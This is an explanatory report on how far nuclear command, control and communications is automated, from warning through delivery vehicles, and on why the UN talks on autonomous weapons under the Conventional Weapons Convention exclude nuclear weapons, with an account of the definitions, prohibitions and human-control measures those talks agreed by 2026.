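# How arms-control agreements treat autonomy in nuclear command and control

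## Which parts of nuclear command can be automated?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other four, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are outside the treaty. Machines have done part of the work of NC3 since the Cold War, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led governments to ask how much more of it to automate.

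Few international texts address this question. Since 2014, states have discussed rules for weapons that select and attack targets without a human, but in a forum on conventional weapons. On nuclear command, there are national policies, a handful of political statements and one UN General Assembly resolution. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it, whereas a political declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks it faces only political consequences. A General Assembly resolution on such a matter is a recommendation that UN members adopt by vote. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes resolution 80/23 of December 2025, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as a source of expectations about responsible conduct but not of legal obligations.

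### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed procedure. Autonomy means that a machine chooses among actions in response to what it senses, without human intervention. AI is a much looser term, used for two quite different ways of building software.

In rule-based AI, developers write the rules themselves (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2024). A rule-based warning program might raise an alert whenever a heat signal passes a certain strength and moves along a ballistic path. Engineers can read the rule, test it and predict what it will do, but they have to rewrite it when conditions change unexpectedly. In machine learning, an algorithm instead works through a large set of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the expected ones. The model then applies those parameters to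 new data. Deep learning does this with many-layered networks. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT are deep-learning systems with billions of parameters. The more parameters a model has, the harder it is to trace why a given input led to a given output.

Whether AI is already used in nuclear command depends on the definition. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count rule-based programs, so they find that nuclear systems have used AI for decades. Mennesson and Harjani count only systems trained on large datasets, and by that definition AI in nuclear command is recent and mostly still planned. Neither definition is wrong, but readers who miss the difference will be either too alarmed or too calm about AI's role.

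Machine learning and autonomy do not always occur together. A trained model that marks possible missile launchers on satellite images for an analyst takes no action, while an underwater vehicle that steers by hand-written rules may set its own course for days.

### The minutes available

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems, many of which the Defense Department is now replacing. They support the decision to use nuclear weapons, which only the President can make.

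If Russia fired missiles at the United States, those launched from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and those from submarines close to the US coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, estimates that satellites would first detect the missiles one minute after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) still estimates that the President would then have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

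The minutes matter because the United States keeps the option of firing its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Officials call this "launch under attack", and outsiders often call it "launch on warning". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, consider the official term misleading because the missiles would leave before any warhead had exploded. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the President's decision until Minuteman missiles, the American silo-based type, reach high altitude at about seven minutes. If that figure still roughly holds, subtracting it gives the deadlines for the launch order in the table below. The table also assigns each step to one of four uses of automation: warning, decision support, launch authority and delivery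 vehicle.

| Step | Use | Attack from Russian territory | Attack from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and assessment | Warning | from about minute 1 | from about minute 1 |
| Conference and advice | Decision support | over by minute 23 | over by minute 8 |
| Decision, authentication, transmission of the order | Launch authority | begins by minute 23 | begins by minute 8 |
| Launch and flight | Delivery vehicle | missiles at high altitude by minute 30 | missiles at high altitude by minute 15 |

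These are outer limits for a President who wants the silo-based missiles to escape. The deadline results from policy as much as from physics. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the alternative of absorbing the attack and striking back with the forces that remain. That would give the President and advisers more time to understand events and lower the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but it would mean a catastrophe on American soil if the alarm was real. Officials have long had doubts about the deadline. A critique from the Carter administration, which the National Security Archive also published, granted that a President could decide within a few minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Speed is the most common argument for automating more of the chain, and it is strongest for a state that has chosen to act before impact.

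### Warning

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust during the four to seven minutes in which its engines burn. They send the data at once to several command centres, including NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), describes how software processes the data. The software compares the signals with preset thresholds and generates an alert when they exceed them. In the American system, two independent kinds of sensor must agree first, so if a satellite reports a launch, a radar or another detector must confirm it. Another program, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, merges the raw feeds and characterises the threat.

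No human decision is needed until a missile-warning alert reaches a command centre, where officers compare it with other sources and judge whether to pass it up the chain of command. The automated part is mainly rule-based. SIPRI describes missile-warning systems as programs that use fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then send the result to human operators for validation.

Machine learning has begun to appear in supporting functions of nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Previously, the data sat in separate systems and operators could not see it all together. Saltini and colleagues expect AI also to distinguish threats from normal activity faster, separate warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. Su and colleagues warn,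 however, that a learning system can report an attack that is not happening. They add that fear of missing a stealthy or very fast attack can push a state to automate more widely and sooner than testing justifies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) draws on a February 2025 workshop of thirty people from government, research and philanthropy. They placed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, at least where older rule-based AI merges streams of data. But a point made at the same workshop was that AI output is more worrying when it informs a rapid decision and people have no chance to validate it, and a missile alert informs a very rapid decision. The low-stakes rating seems sound for merging data by known rules, but it does not extend to a trained model that classifies an event as an attack. In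 1983, even a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist.

### Decision support

If the officers judge the alert credible, the President joins an emergency conference with senior advisers. Decision-support software sorts information, makes predictions or offers recommendations for these people, but they make the formal decision.

Much of nuclear command is already automated. When sensors report a launch, programs calculate each incoming weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time remaining. Other programs automatically track the readiness of American forces. At NORAD and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, decision-assistance software lays out response options and their consequences. Analysts check the output, but, as Saltini and colleagues acknowledge, preconfigured software does a large share of the computation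 because the timelines are so short.

The proposals for AI go beyond computation. One would have a system recommend courses of action within moments. Another would use AI in targeting. Planners have traditionally based American strike options on flight profiles and logistics fixed in advance. In what the Pentagon calls adaptive planning, AI tools could generate, evaluate and re-rank these options continuously as intelligence comes in. The President would still choose, but would depend on options a model had produced minutes earlier, with little time for anyone to ask what it left out.

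The workshop participants put planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses because a model that plans strikes needs large amounts of reliable information on the adversary's capabilities and likely behaviour, and much of what exists is theory or guesswork. SIPRI similarly points out that there have been few nuclear crises from which a model could learn, and fewer still that resemble a world with several nuclear rivals. States also keep their nuclear red lines deliberately vague, so a model would lack data on the thresholds it has to predict. Better algorithms will not fill these gaps, so the objection should also apply to models newer than those SIPRI examined in 2024.

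Nobody has shown that faster analysis gives the President more time to make nuclear decisions, although advocates say it does. The Federation of American Scientists reports that this assumption has not been tested against other ways of gaining time, including changes of doctrine, which might carry less risk. Some participants at its workshop feared that quick analysis could instead encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict.

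### Launch authority

Launch authority is the power to decide on nuclear use and to issue an order that the forces will obey. In the United States, the President holds it alone. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, nobody else has to approve the order and nobody can take it back, even if the alarm that prompted it proves false.

Much of the process around the President's decision to use nuclear weapons is automated. The President proves his identity with a code and states his choice. Pre-programmed systems then compose an emergency action message, the short coded order to the forces, and produce the authenticated signals that carry it. The message travels by several routes so that it will arrive even if an attack destroys some of them. About ten transmitters around the world broadcast to submerged submarines at very low frequencies, because most radio waves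 do not penetrate seawater. E-6B Mercury aircraft can relay orders if the ground stations are destroyed.

The AI proposals for this part of the chain are about communication. Saltini and colleagues suggest that AI could route messages through a network under attack faster than people can. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop mentioned using it to verify identities and signals. Neither proposal would let a machine decide to launch, but in both, a learning system could mistakenly delay a genuine order or accept a forged one, and a person might have no way to notice in time.

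A few people outside government defend giving the nuclear decision itself to a machine. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*, as an example of analysts who want greater reliance on automated systems and even delegation of nuclear decisions to them. The title alludes to Perimeter, the Soviet system for getting a launch order to the missiles if the leadership had been destroyed. Official American policy favours human control. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's nuclear decision. Mishra and Reiner write that "most" nuclear-armed states have policies that require human judgement and authorisation, which leaves open the possibility that some do not.

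### Delivery vehicle

A delivery vehicle is whatever carries the warhead, such as a missile, aircraft or torpedo. Ballistic missiles have always had automatic guidance, and they follow a path determined by the launch and the stored target data. People play no part after launch, and a retaliatory missile takes about as long to reach a distant target as the enemy's missile did. This is automation in the strict sense, because the missile makes no choices.

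Newer nuclear delivery vehicles may operate with some autonomy. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that SIPRI describes as autonomous. President Putin said in February 2024 that it was about to finish its tests. North Korean leader Kim Jong Un has urged engineers to incorporate AI into the country's nuclear torpedoes and other underwater vehicles. The American B-21 Raider, a nuclear-capable bomber, is designed to fly with or without a crew. Su and colleagues also list ways a missile might use AI in flight, such as recognising targets, keeping to an accurate flight path and deciding how to get past missile defences.

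The human role varies more at this stage than anywhere else in the chain. A bomber crew stays with the weapon until release, and commanders can recall the aircraft. A vehicle that spends days underwater and chooses its own route would carry out a human decision that may by then be out of date. This use of automation also most closely resembles the autonomous weapons being discussed in the UN talks.

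### What the United States, Russia and China have disclosed

The United States has disclosed the most, and its language has changed quickly. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI in its passages on supporting presidential decisions. It mentioned only new technologies for display and data analysis. By 2025, the annual statement of STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, had a section on NC3 and AI. In it, Cotton called AI central to modernising NC3, for processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" at every step critical to informing the President's decision on nuclear use or carrying it out. On its face, that promise covers much more than the launch order, since warning and analysis also inform the decision.

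Other officers have set a lower limit on automation. The defence news site TWZ reported that Air Force and Space Force officers at a 2025 Air & Space Forces Association symposium discussed using AI to pass orders, process intelligence and manage maintenance, and stressed that humans would need to be in, or at least on, the loop. The two roles differ considerably in a chain with eight minutes to spare, because a human in the loop has to approve an action before the system can take it, while a human on the loop watches and can step in.

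The two American think tanks that have studied this most closely disagree about how far AI integration has gone. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the Energy Department test their models. As the companies described them, those agreements concern laboratory research and the assessment of national security risks, so they are weak evidence about command systems. The Federation of American Scientists found that rule-based AI is in use in several parts of the nuclear forces, that the military is probably exploring machine learning, and that public reporting leaves it unclear whether generative AI has any role. Its workshop participants thought much of the American system was too old to take on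 AI soon, and knew of no agreed government guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add it. The workshop's assessment dates from early 2025, but it is more specific than the case for rapid integration, and the reported state of the hardware supports it.

The evidence on Russia comes largely from what military authors write. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison of how the three countries discuss the subject, by Alice Saltini, then at the European Leadership Network. Russian sources describe AI as already in use for decision support in day-to-day activities and combat management. They see promise in using it to detect threats rapidly, plan retaliation and help radars recognise targets that older algorithms handle badly. But researchers at Russia's defence ministry, cited by SIPRI, argue that current models are too opaque, fragile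 and hard to control for wide use in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. Russia is also reportedly developing an AI control capability for the S-500 air-defence system, a conventional programme with a bearing on nuclear forces. Apart from Poseidon, this is the closest the public evidence comes to hardware.

Chinese writing stresses early warning, command decisions and missile guidance, though some experts warn against trusting AI too far. Su and colleagues describe a growing network of satellites and long-range radars. Analysts believe its data go to joint theatre command posts. A retired senior colonel of the Rocket Force claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Su and colleagues have so far found no direct link between AI and this effort. Saltini and colleagues think China could adopt new technology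 faster than its rivals because it has no Cold War equipment to work around. But SIPRI cites Chinese defence experts who see the military's inability to build sufficiently trustworthy AI as a roadblock.

Almost none of this describes a nuclear system in service. SIPRI calls information on plans and practices "severely limited" and mostly infers them from what militaries do with AI elsewhere. Saltini and colleagues say they drew inferences from unclassified documents. The meaning of NC3 also varies. According to Su and colleagues, the term refers primarily to software for command-and-control systems in China, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. Secrecy also leads governments to make assumptions about each other's systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing AI in its nuclear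 forces. They feared that in a crisis a government might go further and assume that its adversary had connected its launch systems directly to its warning sensors.

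## Why do the UN talks on autonomous weapons deal only with conventional weapons?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms through separate protocols. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how wars are fought, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions in attack. The nuclear powers had kept their nuclear weapons out of the negotiations that led to the Convention. When states brought autonomous weapons to the same forum in 2013, their talks were therefore also limited to conventional weapons.

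### The condition set in the 1970s

A report by the United Nations Secretary-General traces those negotiations to 1968, when a human rights conference called for better protection of civilians in war and for limits on certain methods and means of warfare. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 2444, which asked the Secretary-General to study the matter with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that looks after the development of international humanitarian law.

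In 1973 the ICRC sent governments drafts of two protocols to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It said it did not intend to raise atomic, bacteriological and chemical warfare, because they were the subject of other agreements and negotiations. While drafting the protocols, it gathered experts to study weapons that may cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It published their findings in 1973 and held further meetings of government experts in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976.

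The diplomatic conference on the two protocols met in Geneva in four sessions between 1974 and 1977 and held "no substantive debate on the nuclear issue", as the International Court of Justice (1996) later noted. This was because the United States would never have taken part without an understanding that the new rules would not apply to nuclear weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2023). In NATO's *Humanitarian Law* (1977), a confidential review finished four months after the conference, the alliance's Military Committee found that three articles would "inhibit essential uses" of nuclear weapons if they applied to them. Article 51 protects civilians from attack, including indiscriminate attack, while Articles 35 and 55 prohibit widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Allied strategy depended on keeping the nuclear option,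 so the committee wanted every ally to endorse the understanding and make it legally effective.

George Aldrich, the chief American negotiator, explained the American position publicly in June 1977. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal, an anti-nuclear campaign body, quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons were "the subject of separate negotiations and agreements". He added that existing principles of international law governed their use in war. The United States therefore accepted that the older rules still applied to nuclear weapons and claimed an exemption only from the new ones.

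### The nuclear statements on Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts that came out of the conference, does not mention nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers that wanted certainty on this point had to make their own statements. The United States and the United Kingdom did so when they signed in December 1977, and the British government repeated its position when it ratified the Protocol two decades later. *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces the British statement that the rules introduced by the Protocol "apply exclusively to conventional weapons" and do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. Ministers made several statements at ratification, and Hansard (1998) records that they drew Parliament's attention to this one in particular.

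France joined the Protocol in 2001. Its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, refers to the ICRC's original draft and treats the Protocol as "exclusively concerning conventional weapons". France excluded nuclear weapons from all the Protocol's provisions, while the United Kingdom excluded them only from the rules that the Protocol introduced, so older rules still apply even where the Protocol repeats them. The difference is small in practice because a state cannot use a declaration on a treaty to escape customary law. Customary law binds all states and consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty.

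The allies argued over the form of these statements. A reservation changes a treaty's effect for the state that makes it, whereas a declaration or understanding claims only to explain what the treaty already means. West German officials thought that several articles arguably covered nuclear weapons, so without a reservation their country might have to bar its allies from storing warheads there. According to the National Security Archive, Britain and the United States replied that a reservation would concede that the treaty covered nuclear weapons. West Germany gave way, and Germany's 1991 declaration limits the new rules on weapons to conventional ones without using the word "nuclear".

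A statement may be a reservation even under another name, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation by what it does, "however phrased or named". The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *The French “Interpretative Declaration” Regarding Nuclear Weapons* used that definition to challenge a similar French statement on the war-crimes provisions of the International Criminal Court's statute, which allows no reservations. Additional Protocol I has no such ban, so the French and British statements have much the same effect whether or not they count as reservations.

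The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 23 reservations and understandings before they could accept it, including one to exclude nuclear weapons. They wrote in 1985 that without this exclusion, the rules on indiscriminate warfare and civilian damage "might severely limit the utility" of nuclear weapons. President Reagan rejected the Protocol in 1987 mainly because it covered wars of national liberation, and his administration thought this would favour terrorists. Wikipedia's article on *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists Pakistan as also having signed without ratifying, and India and Israel as having done neither. China joined in 1983 with a declaration about extradition but none about nuclear weapons.

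### What the 1980 Convention covers

The conference of 1974–1977 could not agree on limits for particular weapons. *Crimes against humanity* (2022), New Statesman's reprint of its report from the final session, attributes this partly to states' lack of data on what different weapons did to people. Agreement was easier to reach on banning weapons that no army had yet deployed, but these were also the least understood. Governments therefore took the subject to a separate UN conference in 1979 and 1980, which produced the CCW.

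The full title of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) limits the treaty to conventional weapons that might be judged "excessively injurious" or indiscriminate, the two faults that the Red Cross experts had studied. The preamble expresses hope that progress in this area might help "the main talks on disarmament". The drafters evidently assumed that other negotiators would deal with the larger weapons.

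Article 1 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines its scope by kind of conflict and lists no weapons. In 1980 it covered wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, and the parties extended it to civil wars in 2001. No article defines "conventional". The convention's title, the subjects of its protocols, and Article 8 keep nuclear weapons out. Under Article 8, parties may propose new protocols only on "other categories of conventional weapons".

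The five protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The convention does not define "conventional weapon". This hardly matters for a nuclear warhead, since nobody calls one conventional, but it matters more for the equipment around the warhead, such as a bomber that can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, or a computer network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

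The Convention's text contains no consensus rule. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, can have the Secretary-General call a conference, which "may agree" on a new protocol. In practice, the Turkish news channel Anews explains, the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that many others support. Each state also chooses which protocols to join. It must accept at least two when it joins the Convention, but it can decline the rest. A government can therefore refuse a new obligation for itself and also stop the others from adopting it in this forum.

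### How autonomous weapons came to this forum

In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, asked the Human Rights Council to call for a moratorium. The Council could debate the subject, but states do not negotiate weapons treaties there. In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following May. The meeting's mandate kept the discussion within the Convention's objectives and purposes, which implicitly limited it to conventional weapons.

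Campaigners had a precedent in the protocol on blinding lasers. States adopted it on 13 October 1995, before such lasers were in general use, and it entered into force in July 1998. It showed that the forum could act on a weapon before there were victims, which had seemed hard in 1977. But the comparison with autonomous weapons is limited. The protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, so a military lawyer can test a device against one intended effect. Autonomy is a way of operating that could appear in a mine, a drone or a submarine, and there is no single injury that identifies it.

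The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons appealed to governments as a forum because of the states that would take part. The University of Oslo publishes the amended treaty, the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), with a list of its 122 parties as of May 2016. The list includes every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Wikipedia's article on the convention puts the present number of parties at 128.

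Treaties that campaigners and sympathetic governments have negotiated elsewhere have had less reach than the CCW. After the CCW's parties settled for restrictions on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states agreed a full ban outside it in 1997. France and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states that have joined the ban. Anyone who wanted rules on autonomous weapons to bind the countries most likely to build them therefore had good reason to begin with the CCW, even though any of those countries could block the outcome.

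None of these reasons concerned nuclear command. No government is known to have chosen the CCW to shield its nuclear forces from scrutiny, although the nuclear-armed states had little reason to object to a forum that did not cover those forces.

### The law that does reach nuclear weapons

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's advisory opinion, issued in July 1996, does not bind states, but it remains the fullest judicial treatment of the subject.

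The International Court of Justice held that IHL applies to every kind of weapon, past, present or future. A few states and writers had doubted that it covered nuclear weapons, since most of its rules were older than the bomb and the conferences of 1949 and 1974–1977 had set the subject aside. The Court held that no legal conclusion follows from the omission in the 1970s. No government before the Court argued that IHL does not apply to nuclear weapons, and American, British and Russian lawyers each accepted that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear use.

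The judges were much less united on what the law requires. They found unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with IHL, and by eleven votes to three that there is no comprehensive ban. They split seven to seven on the best-known passage, which was adopted on the President's casting vote. It states that nuclear use would "generally be contrary" to the rules of armed conflict, but that the Court could not reach a definite conclusion for "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven who voted against this passage had also voted against the finding of no comprehensive ban, so the seven were not all defenders of nuclear weapons.

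Governments apply the law of armed conflict to nuclear planning, at least in stated policy. In 2013, the Obama administration committed to choosing nuclear targets in line with that law's basic principles, according to the National Security Archive. Hayes's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons Laws of Armed Conflict* publishes ten documents of legal guidance on the command's compliance.

The Court was asked about the weapon and did not discuss the separate matter of who or what decides to launch it. Under the rules it applied, the legality of an attack depends on its target, its effects and the circumstances that justify it. If a President and a program each ordered the same strike on a missile field under the same conditions, the expected civilian deaths and the military advantage weighed against them would be the same.

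IHL's rules on precautions, which are addressed to people, bear more closely on the launch decision. In its 1998 statement, the United Kingdom said that commanders and others must decide on the basis of "their assessment of the information" reasonably available to them. A duty to assess presupposes someone who can do it, which is probably the best argument that IHL already rules out handing the decision over completely. But the requirement is minimal, because no rule fixes the person's rank, how long they must have to decide or how much of the information may come from a machine. The United Kingdom also reads the duty to call off an unlawful attack as binding only those with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so, and nobody can call off a ballistic missile once it has left its silo.

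The law of self-defence has a similar gap. The UN Charter permits a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the Court held unanimously that nuclear use outside the Charter's conditions is unlawful. On its face, a launch in response to a false alarm would be unlawful, because no attack had occurred. But the Charter does not specify how certain a warning must be, or whether an officer must confirm a sensor's warning.

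Weapons reviews are the only procedure that applies before anything goes wrong. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. NATO's Military Committee considered this rule a codification of customary law in 1977. Lawyers still disagree about that, but if it is right, the duty covers nuclear weapons despite the statements excluding them, and binds the United States despite its refusal to ratify the Protocol.

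Even on the wider reading, a review would cover some kinds of nuclear automation but not others. An autonomous nuclear torpedo is plainly a new weapon. A program that classifies missile warnings or ranks strike options harms nobody by itself, and a government could argue that it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. Each state also carries out its own reviews, and Article 36 does not require it to publish them.

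### Was the exclusion worth its price?

The argument for leaving nuclear weapons out is that governments would not have reached an agreement otherwise. The evidence for this is good for the 1970s, because it comes from the confidential papers of the governments involved. Additional Protocol I now has 175 parties, and its rules on protecting civilians have shaped how armies fight even in countries that have not joined. But the nuclear powers were slow to keep their side of the bargain. The United Kingdom did not ratify the protocol until 1998, and France did not join until 2001. The United States had asked for the protocol not to mention nuclear weapons, but then listed that omission among its objections because the Joint Chiefs would have preferred an explicit exclusion.

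Critics answer that the negotiators excluded the gravest case, nuclear weapons, from law meant to protect civilians. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal goes further and claims that the Protocols grew out of concern for civilians in a nuclear war. The record of 1968 suggests a broader aim, protecting people in all armed conflicts, but the omission is hard to defend on principle under that aim too. Aldrich defended it on the practical ground that other negotiations were dealing with nuclear weapons. That was true of missile numbers and nuclear tests in 1977, but in 2013 no negotiations anywhere dealt with automation in nuclear command.

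That weakens the original justification, but the CCW is still not a good place to fill the gap. Its parties have struggled to agree on conventional weapons alone, and their November 2026 review conference gave the experts two more years without deciding whether any new rules should be binding. If nuclear command had also been on the agenda, eight nuclear-armed governments would have had another reason to withhold consensus.

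## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed?

After twelve years of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), governments have agreed on eleven guiding principles, a set of "elements" for a future instrument, and a mandate to write that instrument by 2028. None of this creates new legal duties. The elements date from September 2026 and are probably the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted.

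### From informal meetings to a drafting mandate

The first meeting, in May 2014, was informal, as were those in 2015 and 2016. Delegates heard from specialists but had no mandate to draft anything. In 2016 the parties held their Fifth Review Conference, one of the meetings they hold about every five years to review the Convention. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) there, which first met in 2017. Despite the name, its members are national delegations, and it works by consensus.

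In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles neither define nor prohibit autonomous weapons, which made them easy to accept.

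In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let all governments take part, because those that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft and the rest could treat them as guidelines.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks from 2024 to 2026, with ten days of formal meetings a year. At the second session of 2024 he put forward a "rolling text", a draft that he compiled from states' proposals and kept revising. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025, 5 June 2026 and 7 July 2026. The final session opened on 31 August 2026. The chair circulated another version on 3 September, and delegates changed the text again before they adopted the final report.

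### The definition

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The system still counts as autonomous if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, selection is the core of the definition. A person chooses the target when using a decision-support tool, which informs that choice, or an ordinary guided weapon, which goes to the chosen target.

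The adopted version keeps the three functions but changes the wording around them. The weapons and components no longer have to be functionally integrated, only "operating together", and they must be capable of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life". Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes the text in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Sari thinks the first change widens the definition. He gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination may differ in the next attack. Equipment that is not itself a weapon could then fall within the definition,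 and perhaps within the duty to review new weapons, because it might contribute to targeting. The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that different delegates understood differently. His statement is evidence of the group's intent, but Sari's reading fits the words at least as well, and the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

The second change came out of a long dispute about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how some delegations objected that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that autonomous weapons also injure people and destroy objects. On the last day, the chair read out his understanding of the compromise, which is recorded in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. By his account, whether a system is covered depends on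 what it can do. The group had considered definitions based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design, but had not adopted them. A system that can kill without human intervention is therefore covered even when a commander uses it only against equipment.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the system only a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and it selects which ones to hit, it still meets the definition.

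### What the elements prohibit

The December draft prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with international humanitarian law for some other reason. It also prohibited using LAWS to attack civilians. All of these acts were already unlawful with any weapon.

Another prohibition, more specific to autonomy, barred the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A commander could break this rule even with a weapon that works as designed, if nobody could foresee what it would do where it was used. The ICRC (2026) wanted the prohibitions kept intact and singled this one out in its comments on the July draft.

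Under one paragraph of the draft, which went beyond use, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not comply with IHL. The chair removed it on 3 September. According to another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the text did not mention transfers or the risk that weapons would end up with someone else. As a result, the prohibitions deal mainly with how armies use the weapons and much less with how states build and trade them.

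### Human judgement and control

According to the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful. The adjective makes the amount of control depend on the weapon and its surroundings. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea presumably needs less than a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. The draft listed five measures that states should take:

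- keep the system under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
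- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Commanders can exercise control largely by setting limits before they activate the weapon and keeping the ability to stop it afterwards. This is much less control than having a human "in the loop", although news reports about the talks often equate the two.

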